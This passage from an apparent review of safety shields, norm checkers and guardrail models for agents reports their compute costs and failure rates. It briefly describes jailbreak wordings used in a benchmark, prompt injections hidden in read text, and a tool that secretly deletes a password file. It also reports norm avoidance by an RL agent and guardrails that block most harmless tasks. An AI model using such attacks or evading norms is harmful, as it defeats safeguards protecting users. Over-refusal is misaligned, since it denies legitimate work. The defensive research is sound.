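|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps, 6 × 6 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Maze with traps, 10 × 10 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Maze with traps, 16 × 16 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Maze with traps, 20 × 20 | stopped | 1,605 s |
| Evading a robot, size 8 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Evading a robot, size 16 | stopped | 9,601 s |

Splitting the shield saves no time on the smallest map and still takes more than two and a half hours on the largest. The avoidance guarantee still holds, provided that the model includes every move that is actually possible. On average, unshielded agents broke the safety rule 3,153 times during training, while agents with either kind of shield never did. The smaller shields were worse at steering the agent towards its goal during training, when 75% of runs succeeded, compared with 90% for a single shield. After training, both reached 95%.

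### Solving a small problem at every step

Another approach is to compute a safe action only for the agents' current state, without a table. Control barrier functions do this for systems that move continuously, such as cars and drones. The function measures a safety margin, for example the gap between two vehicles minus the smallest acceptable gap. At each step, a filter finds the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the margin from shrinking too fast. If the margin may shrink by at most a fifth per step, a margin of 10 metres can fall to 8 and then 6.4, but never to zero.

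The work of a joint filter grows much more slowly than a shield's table. According to *Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a joint filter for *n* agents has about *n*² constraints, or 100 for ten agents and 10,000 for a hundred. By contrast, each extra agent multiplied the number of pairs on the 10 × 10 grid by 500.

If each vehicle runs its own filter, the load per computer falls further. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) presents a filter of this kind that runs in real time even in dense traffic. Each vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step and then computes its own action.

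A fast filter is of little use if it can't find an allowed action. A car can brake only so hard, and a filter that looks just one step ahead may let the car reach a state where no available action satisfies the condition. The optimisation then has no solution and the guarantee is lost. Some systems respond with an emergency stop, which may not be safe either.

Xu and colleagues avoid this with a filter that predicts further ahead, but only for a single manoeuvre. Before allowing an action, it predicts what would happen if every vehicle then braked to a standstill along its route, and it uses the smallest margin anywhere in that prediction. If braking was safe at the previous step, it is still available at this one, so the filter can always find an allowed action. This takes much less computation than solving the full safety game, but it is stricter, since it rules out situations that a vehicle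 could escape only by accelerating. The filter prevented every collision in simulations on maps of a real roundabout and intersection. In a comparison with 1,264 recorded human drivers, the median travel time with the filter was 14% shorter. The guarantee assumes that all the vehicles cooperate, that their messages arrive reliably and without delay, and that they move exactly as the model predicts.

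Without such messages, a filter has to be conservative. In *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025), each agent assumes the others will take the worst possible actions. If the filter finds an action under that assumption, the joint safety condition holds whatever the others do. But the filter may find no such action even where a centralised one would. Local shields for the cars in the column fail for much the same reason.

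Agents that join or leave a group cause another problem, because a new arrival can immediately make the current state unsafe. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues, 2026) allows this but guarantees that the group recovers. The method measures how far each agent is from safety and requires the sum of these distances to fall over time. One agent may become less safe for a while to make room for another, as when a car moves closer to the one ahead so that a new car can fit in behind. The researchers ran the method in real time on a platoon of miniature race cars. The method suits rules that tolerate a short violation, such as a minimum following distance, but not a ban on collisions.

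In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, filters and shields performed about equally well. Both prevented every collision with 4, 8 and 12 agents. Dynamic shields led to slightly more reward with 12 agents and slightly less with 4, but these differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The main limitation of barrier functions is that they need a numerical margin that changes gradually, which suits distances and speeds. A rule such as "no robot gives way four times in a row" is easier to express in a shield's temporal logic.

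### Training with a shield, and removing it

Shields add little to training time. Adalat and colleagues trained each system for a million steps, which took 0.72 to 1.04 hours for independent, unshielded agents using a standard algorithm. Ordinary shields increased this time by 2% to 14% in the four environments where the researchers could use them. Contract shields increased it by 0% to 10% across all six environments.

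The effect on what agents learn is often larger. Brorholt and colleagues used their guarantees to train agents one at a time, in what they call cascading learning. Training starts with an agent whose experience doesn't depend on any of the others, then moves on to agents that depend only on those already trained. This works only if the dependencies contain no loop. In the column of cars, the score was the sum of all the gaps over 100 seconds, so lower was better. Cascading learning scored 26,435, or about 29 metres per gap. Shielded agents acting at random scored 71,871, and a single shielded policy for all nine cars did hardly any better. In the chemical plant, where lower was also better, cascading learning scored 172, compared with 292 for a single policy. However, each agent optimises only its own score, so the group may still miss the best joint result.

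An operator could remove the shield after training to save computation. In the Snake experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, however, the agent won less often without the shield it had trained with. Xu and colleagues describe the underlying problem that a filter corrects actions without changing the policy, so a policy that relies on the filter keeps producing unsafe actions. They add the barrier condition to the reward early in training, which penalizes the agent as soon as it leaves too little room to brake, well before a collision is imminent. This makes the policy safer and should reduce how often the filter intervenes, but they keep the filter on in deployment.

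Removing the shield would also save little time in most of these designs. A look-up in a precomputed table takes less than half a millisecond, and Xu and colleagues' filter already runs in real time. Only shields that the system recomputes during the run, such as dynamic shields, are likely to use enough computing to make removal tempting.

Better performance may be the stronger temptation to drop the shield. Brorholt and colleagues also trained the nine cars without shields, using a standard algorithm and a heavy penalty for unsafe states. Most of these policies performed worse than the shielded ones, and many still crashed. But the best one reached a cost of 16,854, 36% lower than the best shielded result, because its cars drove very close together at the risk of a crash.

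## What does it cost to check actions against written norms?

A shield enforces its safety rule without exceptions, which suits a ban on collisions. But many moral and legal norms have exceptions, some conflict with each other, and some apply only after an agent has broken another norm. Checking them can still be quick; in the best-measured system, the logical reasoning takes about a millisecond per step. The larger burdens come from what agents do when a rule blocks them, and from the human work of writing rules that fit what happens in practice.

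### From a norm to a list of permitted moves

The normative supervisor is a norm checker that sits between an agent's representation of its environment and its trained policy. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues presented the first version in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) and tested it at greater length in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022).

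The researchers used a Pac-Man game with 97 food pellets and two ghosts that move at random. The ghosts normally kill the player, but eating a "power pellet" makes them scared, and the player can then eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added a "vegan" norm that forbids eating ghosts. This is a toy norm, and they say the game offers few chances to work with meaningful ethical norms. But obeying the norm means giving up points, and the researchers were able to add exceptions and conflicts.

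At every step, the agent sends the supervisor the positions of all the characters, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available moves. A translator turns this into facts and adds the norms. "Do not eat ghosts" mentions neither positions nor moves, so it isn't enough to determine whether the agent may go north. The supervisor also needs constitutive norms, which define one thing as counting as another. Under one of them, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within one step of the cell that Pac-Man would enter.

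SPINdle, a theorem prover, identifies the moves that the norms forbid. The supervisor removes them from the list of possible moves, and the policy picks the best of the rest. Because the check comes before the choice, the agent never proposes a forbidden move and so never has to choose again.

### When two norms conflict

The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can defeat another. Neufeld gives an example with two norms for a driver:

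- You may not exceed the speed limit.
- If your child is dying and you are driving to the hospital, you ought to exceed it.

The designer also states that the second norm takes priority. To decide whether the driver ought to speed, the prover first looks for a rule that supports speeding and whose conditions hold. It then checks whether every rule for the opposite conclusion either doesn't apply or is overridden by a stronger rule. With a dying child in the car, the second norm applies and overrides the first, so the prover concludes that the driver ought to speed. Without the child, only the first norm applies. If the designer had stated no priority, neither norm would override the other and the prover would reach neither conclusion.

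A harder case is the contrary-to-duty obligation, a norm that applies only once the agent has broken another one. In a standard example, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the temporal logic behind most shields can't properly express such obligations. Their own logic can, but it can't handle time, so a shield is still better for rules about sequences of actions.

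### A millisecond for most steps, and longer for a dilemma

In the vegan games, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to draw its conclusions, and at most 97 milliseconds, on an ordinary laptop. It rarely had to process more than 50 rules. The translator helps keep the number down by writing constitutive norms only for the current positions, which Neufeld and colleagues found faster than giving the prover every possible rule at once.

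Sometimes every available move breaks a norm, for example when Pac-Man stands in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side. To find the least bad move, the supervisor assumes each move in turn, runs the prover again and scores the move by the number of norms that apply minus the number that the move defeats. This took 45.6 milliseconds on average and 114 at most. The check is therefore slowest when the agent faces a dilemma. A robot that makes ten decisions per second has 100 milliseconds for each, which is enough for the average dilemma but not for the slowest.

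Reasoning time grows linearly with the size of the rule set. If that held exactly, 50,000 rules would take about a second. This is much better than the exponential growth of a shield. Each agent in a group could also run its own supervisor, in which case total computation would grow linearly with the number of agents.

That works only for norms about what one agent does. Some norms, like the warehouse rule about blocking loaded robots, depend on the agents' joint action. Four agents with five moves each have 625 possible joint actions. In the Pac-Man tests, finding the lesser evil took at least 9 milliseconds for each move compared, since there were never more than five moves to compare. At that rate, comparing 625 joint actions would take nearly six seconds. Nobody has measured this, because the published tests had only one supervised agent.

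The prover's running time is also only part of the supervisor's. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) repeated the Pac-Man test using answer set programming, in which a programmer states conditions and a solver searches for the solutions that meet them best. The average running time, apparently for a whole game, was 6.7 seconds, compared with 10.1 seconds for the original supervisor. But the scores imply that a game lasts fewer than 300 moves, and 300 runs of SPINdle at 1.1 milliseconds each would take about a third of a second. Even allowing for a different laptop, most of the 10.1 seconds was probably spent on the game itself, on translation and on passing data between programs. The overhead can't be calculated without a time for an unsupervised game.

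Neufeld and colleagues call the added computation "not prohibitive" but substantial. They expect it to matter more with larger environments and rule sets, and doubt the method will suit applications that must process large amounts of data very quickly. They accept these drawbacks because a person can read the system's reasons.

### Why some moral questions take much longer

The supervisor is fast partly because it only has to check whether a move that is available now breaks a written rule. Other moral questions are much harder to compute. Suppose a robot receives 40 requests for help, some of which exclude each other, and has to find which of about a trillion combinations does the most good. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of requests. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2024), the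 philosopher Jakob Stenseke analysed problems from the three main traditions in ethics, which judge acts by their consequences, by duties or by the character of the person acting. He found most of the problems intractable in some respect. Such proofs concern exact answers to the worst cases, so they don't rule out good approximations or quick solutions to small problems. Answer set programming can also take exponential time in the worst case, yet Hatschka and colleagues' solver was the faster one in Pac-Man. The proofs do suggest that scaling up the millisecond check won't produce an ethical evaluator that weighs all the consequences of an action.

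### Answering every question in advance

A supervisor often proves the same thing many times, because many situations differ only in facts that the norms don't mention. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) removes this repetition with a normative filter, an idea borrowed from shields. Before training starts, the software runs the prover once for each action under every combination of the facts that the norms mention, and it stores the number of violations so that later checks can look it up.

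The test used a game about a travelling merchant who collects wood and ore and carries them to a market. Building the filter took 484 milliseconds. Training for 3,000 episodes then took 21 milliseconds instead of 4.5 seconds. The filter saved about 1.5 milliseconds per episode, so after about 330 episodes it had saved as much time as it took to build.

The filter's weakness is that the number of combinations doubles with each additional fact. With five actions and 1.1 milliseconds per proof, the filter would take about six seconds to build for 10 facts, an hour and a half for 20, and more than two months for 30. Neufeld acknowledges that the full set may be prohibitively large and suggests leaving out combinations that can't occur. The filter therefore brings back the exponential growth that makes shields computationally demanding, although this growth depends on the number of facts in the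 norms and not directly on the size of the map. The operator also has to rebuild the filter whenever a norm changes, whereas the original supervisor can use a new norm at the next step.

### Lost games

The time per check doesn't include the effect on an agent's performance when it can't do what it planned. In the large maze, the vegan norm barely changed the win rate of an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts, which won 90.7% of games with the supervisor and 90.9% without it. The agent's average score fell from 1,608 to 1,210 with the supervisor, mainly because it no longer earned points for eating ghosts.

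Neufeld obtained a very different result in a smaller maze of 5 × 3 cells with one ghost. The test compared an agent trained only on the game score with one also penalized for each violation during training.

| What the agent learned from | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | off | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Score only | on | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
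| Score and norms | off | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Score and norms | on | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

When used alone, the supervisor stopped the violations, but the agent's wins fell by almost a third. The policy had been trained without the norm, so the agent kept heading for places where the supervisor would stop it. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that plans a route along a private road. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance and it has to turn back, although it could have chosen another route at the start. If the road leading there is one-way, the car can't turn back without breaking a different rule.

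An agent that learned the norm in training and kept the supervisor afterwards did best on every measure except ghosts eaten. It ate one in 1,000 games, when it accidentally collided with a ghost just as it ate the power pellet. An agent with the training but no supervisor broke the norm once every seven games, so the runtime check was still needed, as with shields.

A badly chosen norm can do far more harm than the computing time needed to check it. Neufeld and colleagues tried a stricter rule that kept Pac-Man away from the power pellets, so that no ghost would become scared. The agent ate no ghosts and could in theory still win, but it won only 13.9% of its games. The policy often selected a move towards a power pellet. When the supervisor removed that move, the next-best option was sometimes to stand still, and the agent did so until something in the game changed or a ghost caught it.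 With a still wider forbidden area, which also contained ordinary food, the agent won no games.

### Rule checkers for language-model agents

Checkers of this kind for language-model agents mostly enforce safety and security rules, and their published times are similarly short. AgentSpec checks an agent's proposed action against rules that the agent's operator has written. Evaluating one condition takes about 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents' tasks take 10 to 25 seconds. At 3 milliseconds each, 100 evaluations would add 0.3 seconds, or 3% of the shortest task. This fits the comparison of guardrails for embodied agents, in which AgentSpec's time rounded to zero. ProbGuard, which estimates how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state later, also takes milliseconds.

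VIGIL takes much longer, at 4.38 seconds per trace (the record of one run). About 4 seconds of this (92.5%) is a single call to a language model, which translates the rules into a form that the checker can process. The online check itself takes 0.27 seconds. If the same rules apply to many runs, an operator could in principle translate them once and store the result. The 4 seconds would then be spent only once, during setup, like the time needed to compute a shield.

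Tests of another checker, Agent-C, seem to contradict these figures. These tests include benign tasks, in which nobody is trying to make the agent do harm.

| Guard | Average time for a benign task | Extra time | Time overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 s | | |
| AgentSpec | 409 s | 76 s | 23% |
| Agent-C | 480 s | 147 s | 44% |

Evaluating conditions can't explain AgentSpec's 76 seconds, because at 3 milliseconds each, that would take about 25,000 evaluations in a single task. The most likely explanation is recovery from blocks, the last term of the accounting identity, since the language model has to write another round after each blocked tool call. At five seconds per round, 15 extra rounds would account for almost all of the 76 seconds. The two sets of measurements would then be compatible, since one covers only the check and the other also includes everything the agent does because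 of it.

The same explanation probably accounts for much of Agent-C's 147 seconds. Agent-C enforces rules about the order of actions, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening the account. It uses a logic solver while the language model writes a tool call and makes the model produce a compliant one. Part of the extra time may therefore come from writing tool calls more slowly.

Averages alone can't show how much of the extra time is wasted. On a benign task, some blocks are false alarms that waste the agent's time, while others stop it from skipping a required step. An unguarded agent that never confirms the customer's identity, for example, finishes sooner than a guarded agent that does. Better rules would remove the delays caused by false alarms but should keep those caused by required steps. To tell them apart, researchers would have to count the blocked calls, judge whether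 each block was right and time what followed.

A faster rule engine would save almost nothing here. If AgentSpec evaluated its conditions instantly, the benign tasks would still take about 409 seconds. To reduce the delay, an operator should first examine how often the rules block acceptable actions, and then how well refusals describe what the agent may do instead.

### Writing the rules

Runtime measurements also leave out the human work of writing the rules. The vegan norm is one short sentence, but to apply it, the researchers had to define "eating" in terms of positions and directions, separately for each of Pac-Man's five actions. Hatschka and colleagues had the same problem with their own method, where even simple obligations could require many constraints. They expect norms about maintaining a condition to be harder still. "See to it that the child stays dry" forbids splashing the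 child, but someone may also have to write a rule that requires keeping the child indoors when rain is coming.

Designers can also get the translation wrong. The first supervisor handled "moving north counts as eating a ghost" by rewriting it as "if eating a ghost is forbidden, moving north is forbidden". This worked for prohibitions, but Neufeld later showed that it fails for obligations that an agent can fulfil in more than one way. Suppose the merchant has to negotiate when bandits attack, and both handing over the goods and singing count as negotiating. The old translation makes both actions obligatory. Since the agent can only do one thing at a time, each obligation also forbids the other action, and the prover finds a conflict where none exists. The correction, which came three years after the first supervisor, checks whether a required result would be missing after the action. Using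 a language model to translate rules, as VIGIL does, saves labour, but the model can make similar mistakes, and the checker will then enforce the mistranslated rule every time.

A fast, logically correct check can still miss violations that its rules did not foresee. In one variant of the game, Pac-Man was allowed to eat the orange ghost but not the blue one. The agent still occasionally ate the blue ghost without breaking any rule, when Pac-Man and the ghost entered the cell with the power pellet in the same step. The ghost wasn't scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the move was legal, but the ghost was scared by the time they met, and Pac-Man ate it.

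When the supervisor finds no compliant move, it saves a report with the positions of all the characters. Neufeld and colleagues used these reports to identify four places in the maze where the agent might be unable to comply, and they added a rule by hand to keep it away from them when a ghost was near. In 100 games with the new rule, the agent ate no blue ghosts and won 87 games, compared with 94 before, although the difference in wins may be due to chance. When the group repeated the test with a better-trained agent and 1,000 games, the agent ate no blue ghosts even without the extra rule. The group had thus spent time on a rule that more training made unnecessary in practice, though it still offers some protection against a rare accident. They could inspect all the dangerous places in a maze, but no one could list every dangerous situation for an agent that handles email and bank accounts.

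Alcaraz, whose "Pinocchio" thesis builds on Neufeld's work, thinks this limits how far the approach can scale. Methods that reason from explicit norms often struggle in large, uncertain or continuous environments, where the consequences of an action are unclear. The thesis proposes an algorithm that extracts from data the reasons for suspending a norm, or for applying it after all, so that designers don't have to think of every reason themselves. This would move some of the work from people to computers, but somebody would still have to decide whether the extracted reasons are good.

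Exceptions also create a problem that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. An agent may learn to bring about the circumstances in which a norm no longer applies, much as a company might split a large payment to stay below a reporting threshold. Neufeld and colleagues had already observed something close to this. They let Pac-Man eat any ghost for the rest of the game once it had broken the vegan norm. Over 1,000 games it ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 under the plain vegan norm. Only 55 of the 97 counted as violations, so the violation count left out almost half of the ghosts eaten. The researchers attribute the increase to the effect of the extra points on the agent's learning, which led it into more situations where it couldn't avoid eating a ghost.

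People can change explicit rules without retraining the agent, which is an advantage over methods that build the norms into its policy. One such method, the normative restraining bolt, attaches penalties to violations so that the agent learns to avoid them. According to AIhub, a website about AI research, designers have to tune the penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever the norms change. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) adapts the method to neural networks because most existing approaches suit only environments with a modest number of states.

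Even with a separate supervisor, changing the norms can require changing the agent. Neufeld gave an agent that had learned the vegan norm explicit permission to eat blue ghosts, but it kept avoiding them. Its policy took in only the number of nearby ghosts, not their colour, so it couldn't learn the difference. The agent began to eat blue ghosts only after Neufeld added a separate input for each colour and retrained it. Choosing such inputs means comparing the norms with what the agent can perceive, and Neufeld warns that this manual work could become unfeasible in more complex settings.

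## How much delay and compute does a guardrail model add to one agent?

Guardrail models can judge requests and actions that no rule-writer foresaw, but every check requires running a neural network. For a single agent, measured delays range from about a tenth of a second per check to more than three minutes per task. They vary mostly with how much text the guardrail generates, how often it runs and what the agent does after a block. Model size is a poor predictor of speed. In Uber's tests, a model with 30 billion parameters answered faster than one with 7 billion. The measurements cover physical harm, security and harmful content, but only a few isolated cases cover ethical norms.

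### Six guardrails on the same household tasks

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* tests different guardrails on the same agent, which makes the comparison fairer. The agent controls a simulated household robot. A language model turns each instruction into a sequence of basic actions, and the simulator carries them out. The researchers used 300 harmless instructions and 300 dangerous ones, with risks such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. They disguised the dangerous ones with five jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safety training. One presents the request as part of a fictional sandbox, and another has a language model reword it over ten rounds. The researchers ran the tests with two planning models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, both of which are now old.

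Two of the six guardrails, Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, are trained classifiers that return a result in a single call. RoboGuard uses a language model to translate general safety rules into formal logic for the room the robot is in, then checks the plan against the translated rules. In MADRA, several language-model agents debate the instruction. RoboSafe reasons about every action just before the robot performs it. AgentSpec is the rule engine from the previous section.

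| Guardrail | How it decides | Its own time per task | Harm done, GPT-4o | Harm done, DeepSeek | Harmless instructions blocked, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 47.7% | 41.9% | |
| AgentSpec | Written rules | 0.00 s | 35.6% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | One model call | 0.12–0.60 s | 20.1% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| EMBGuard | One model call | 0.12–0.60 s | 19.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
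| RoboGuard | Model writes rules for the scene | 7.59 s | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| MADRA | Debate between models | 9.72 s | 13.4% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| RoboSafe | Model reasons about each action | 22.81 s | 5.8% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

The times are averages over harmless tasks with GPT-4o and exclude the planner and the simulator. The range of 0.12 to 0.60 seconds covers eight versions of the two classifiers. The safety figures for those classifiers are for the versions that read only the instruction, before the agent starts planning.

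With GPT-4o, RoboSafe was the slowest guardrail, at 22.81 seconds, and had the lowest harm rate. But it also blocked 91% of the harmless instructions in that test, and the robot completed only 11% of the harmless tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail. A guardrail that refused everything would prevent all harm and need no computing, so RoboSafe's low harm rate is little evidence that its delay is worthwhile.

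With DeepSeek as the planner, the slow designs lost most of their advantage. MADRA's debate took at least sixteen times as long as Llama Guard and let through more harm. The researchers suggest that debate is more sensitive to how an attack is worded, since some of the attacks adapt to the planner.

When Llama Guard also received the robot's camera image, the share of dangerous instructions it failed to stop before planning rose from 40% to 54%. The researchers suspect that a picture of an ordinary kitchen or living room makes the warning signs in the text harder to detect. The image did reduce false alarms, for example from 21.7% to 11.7% when Llama Guard checked finished plans.

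The researchers also timed whole tasks. With the two classifiers, harmless tasks took between 0.96 and 1.15 times as long as without a guardrail. The figure can fall below 1 because a blocked task ends early. MADRA multiplied the time by 2.67, RoboGuard by 2.77 and RoboSafe by 4.45. If the delay measured for each of these three accounts for its whole increase, an unguarded task lasted about 5.8 seconds based on MADRA's delay of 9.72 seconds, 4.3 based on RoboGuard's and 6.6 based on RoboSafe's. A physical robot would probably need much longer for the same chores, so the delay would be a smaller share of its time.

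### How much the guardrail writes

Long responses add delay because language models generate text far more slowly than they process input. The 4-billion-parameter guardrail in *StepGuard* generates a short analysis before it labels a tool call safe or unsafe. It averaged 195.5 tokens and 599.9 milliseconds per check, or about 3 milliseconds per token. The label itself needs only a few of those tokens, and at the same speed a ten-token answer would take about 30 milliseconds, plus the time to process the input. Two 7-billion-parameter guardrails, TS-Guard and ShieldAgent, generated 222 and 250 tokens in the same test and took about 0.9 seconds each.

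Having a guardrail write out its reasoning might be worth the delay if it led to better decisions. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a model called ARBITER to check users' prompts for harmful content. It doesn't inspect agents' actions. ARBITER writes the strongest case that a prompt is harmless, then the strongest case that it is harmful, then a comparison of the two. It then labels the prompt and, if the label is harmful, lists the words that indicated harm. It processes the prompt once and reuses the result for every stage, but it has to write the stages one after another. At StepGuard's speed, every hundred tokens of this reasoning would add about 0.3 seconds, and ARBITER may take longer because it is twice as large.

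Islam and colleagues trained a version of ARBITER on each of three datasets and tested each version on all three. They scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if a guardrail catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms. In eight of the nine tests, ARBITER scored 0.2 to 6.3 points higher than a version of the same model that answered directly, and in the ninth it scored 3.2 points lower.

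This gain can't be credited to reasoning alone, because ARBITER's training also gave extra weight to the final label so that the long reasoning text didn't outweigh it. The main comparison doesn't include a model that combined this training with direct answers. With ordinary training, arguing both sides made the model worse than answering directly in eight of the nine tests, in one case by 22 points. Arguing both sides therefore always adds delay, but whether it improves accuracy depends on how the model was trained.

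*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* also tested longer reasoning. The researchers used a model with 9 billion parameters as a guardrail and switched on its "thinking" mode, which makes it reason at length before answering. The agent's refusal rate rose from 97.7% to 98.3% on harmful tasks and from 36.9% to 42.6% on harmless ones. The researchers left thinking mode off in their own guardrail.

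A written explanation can still help the operator, or help the agent fix its plan. But if the explanation doesn't improve the verdict, the guardrail could give the verdict first and explain only the actions it blocks. StepGuard's format puts the analysis before the verdict, so the agent waits for the full analysis every time.

### How often the guardrail runs

A check of a tool call can miss what the tool does once it starts. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) includes a test that gives a programming agent a tool described as checking whether a software patch is well formed. The tool does check the patch, but it also deletes a system file that holds group passwords, and nothing in the agent's request reveals the deletion.

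AgentBouncer therefore inspects network traffic and system calls, which are the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. If it denies a request, only that request fails and the tool keeps running. A language model, called the arbiter, assesses how safe each request is and how necessary it is for the task. If a request seems less necessary, the arbiter must have higher confidence that it is safe.

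Each call to AgentBouncer's arbiter took 3.3 seconds and cost $0.00048. An ordinary programming task led to 28,167 decisions on average, and sending nearly all of them to the arbiter would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task. AgentBouncer instead first checks a fixed list of requests that it can allow or deny immediately, which settles 96.69% of the decisions. Stored answers from earlier in the same task settle another 3.28%, leaving 7.8 calls to the arbiter per task.

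Joos and Pradel compared AgentBouncer with AgentSentinel, an earlier system that monitors similar events and made 63.7 model calls per task. Both systems used the language model GPT-5.6 Luna. The times and costs come from 85 programming tasks without any attack.

| | No guardrail | AgentBouncer | AgentSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls for screening, per task | 0 | 7.8 | 63.7 |
| Time overhead | | 79% | 356% |
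| Cost overhead | | 38% | 364% |
| Successful attacks, out of 340 | 99.4% | 10.6% | 33.8% |
| Programming tasks solved, no attack | 71.5% | 72.9% | 76.5% |

Nearly all of AgentSentinel's delay comes from the number of calls it makes. An unguarded task took 60 seconds, so AgentSentinel's 356% overhead adds about 214 seconds. Divided by 63.7 calls, that is 3.4 seconds per call, almost the same as for AgentBouncer's arbiter. The extra cost per call is also close to the arbiter's.

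For AgentBouncer, the arbiter accounts for about 25 of the 47 added seconds. The other 22 probably come from intercepting requests, since 0.8 milliseconds for each of the 28,167 decisions would account for them. The agent seems to have done little extra work, because the added $0.0036 per task is about what the arbiter's calls cost. With a faster arbiter that took 0.6 seconds per call, as StepGuard does, AgentBouncer would still add about 26 seconds.

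More calls didn't mean better protection. AgentSentinel judges an event after it has happened and then stops the program responsible, which is too late if the event deleted a file. In 24 attacks, AgentSentinel stopped the program but the full damage still occurred.

The agent still needs the remaining 7.8 calls per task to do ordinary work. When Joos and Pradel removed the arbiter and denied everything that the fixed list didn't cover, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks. Reusing stored answers also carries a small risk. In one test, the arbiter let a harmless search read a file and extended the permission to the file's whole system folder. A malicious tool later read another file in that folder without a new check. Such reuse accounted for two of the 36 successful attacks.

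### What happens after a block

A block can make a task longer or shorter, depending on when it comes and what the agent does next. In the household tests, Llama Guard ended dangerous tasks after 2% to 6% of the unguarded time when it checked the instruction before planning. When it checked the finished plan, it ended them after 30% to 88% of that time, because the agent had already done the planning. Tasks that RoboGuard stopped took up to 3.81 times as long as unguarded ones, because it makes the agent replan after each rejection and stops the task only if the new plans fail too.

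Planning again can be worthwhile when only part of a task is dangerous. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, but the user's own request may still be harmless. TRIAD, the system in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, can therefore let the action proceed, refuse the whole task, or tell the agent what is wrong and ask for a new plan. It checks each new plan and allows up to three attempts.

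In one test, attackers added their instructions directly to the user's request. An agent based on Qwen3-32B, an open model, followed them in 87% of cases and never finished the user's task. With TRIAD, it followed them in 12% of cases and finished 61% of the tasks. When the same system used TS-Guard, which wasn't trained to guide revisions, the agent followed the attackers' instructions in 10% of cases but finished only 1% of the tasks.

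TRIAD raised the average time per step from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, and most of the delay probably comes from its first check of the agent's plan. It triggered replanning in only 1,885 of 12,075 rounds, or 16%. If the share was the same in the timing test, and if a new plan takes as long as the original, replanning and rechecking would account for about 0.9 of the 5.1 added seconds and the first check for the other 4.2. Even the least affected step took 2.23 seconds longer. The guardrail generates a five-part analysis of up to 512 tokens at every step, including the 84% of rounds in which it doesn't trigger replanning.

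TRIAD's guardrail also needs its own hardware. The researchers ran it on one Nvidia A100 chip and the agent on two, so screening increased the number of chips by half. The guardrail can sit idle while the agent plans or uses a tool, so an operator could share it between several agents.

The delay that blocks cause is easier to see in the figures for StepGuard and ShieldAgent, which screened the same agent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Subtracting each guardrail's share of the total time gives the time taken by the rest of the task.

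| | StepGuard | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per task | 4.22 | 5.86 |
| Time per check | 0.60 s | 0.90 s |
| Guardrail time per task | 2.53 s | 5.25 s |
| Guardrail's share of total time | 7.24% | 12.04% |
| Total time (guardrail time ÷ share) | 34.9 s | 43.6 s |
| Time outside the guardrail | 32.4 s | 38.4 s |

Tasks took 8.7 seconds longer with ShieldAgent than with StepGuard, but ShieldAgent's checks account for only 2.7 of those seconds. The agent's own work took up the other 6. ShieldAgent most likely blocked more legitimate actions, so the agent had to look for alternatives, which would also explain the extra checks. The agent completed 85.3% of its legitimate tasks with ShieldAgent, compared with 90.7% with StepGuard and 89.7% with no guardrail.

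ShieldAgent also gave much less protection than StepGuard here. Prompt injections succeeded in 25.1% of cases without a guardrail, 18.1% with ShieldAgent and 1.2% with StepGuard. StepGuard did less well on AgentHarm, which includes both harmful requests, such as fraud or harassment, and harmless tasks. It reduced the score for harmful actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of the harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

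In a manual review of 307 of StepGuard's false alarms, 44% involved legitimate uses of sensitive tools, and another 26% involved an agent that had encountered something suspicious and handled it safely. An agent that works mainly with payments or private files may therefore be blocked more often than the AgentDojo average suggests.

The worst results come from guardrails that don't suit the agent's work. Joos and Pradel also had Llama Guard 4, a general classifier with 12 billion parameters, check every tool call of their programming agent. In runs without attacks, it blocked 72% of the calls, mostly those that wrote files or ran scripts, and the agent solved 1.2% of its tasks. AgentBouncer denied an action during 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of the calls failed as a result. For example, when it stops a file listing from looking up user names, the listing still completes but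 shows user numbers instead.

### A guardrail in commercial use

Uber's guardrail, described by Pal and colleagues, shows how fast a check can be when it writes only one token. Customers wait for one check before the agent starts and another before they see the reply, so Uber limited each check to under 100 milliseconds. That ruled out models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because sending requests to outside servers took too long. Uber then compared models it could run itself.

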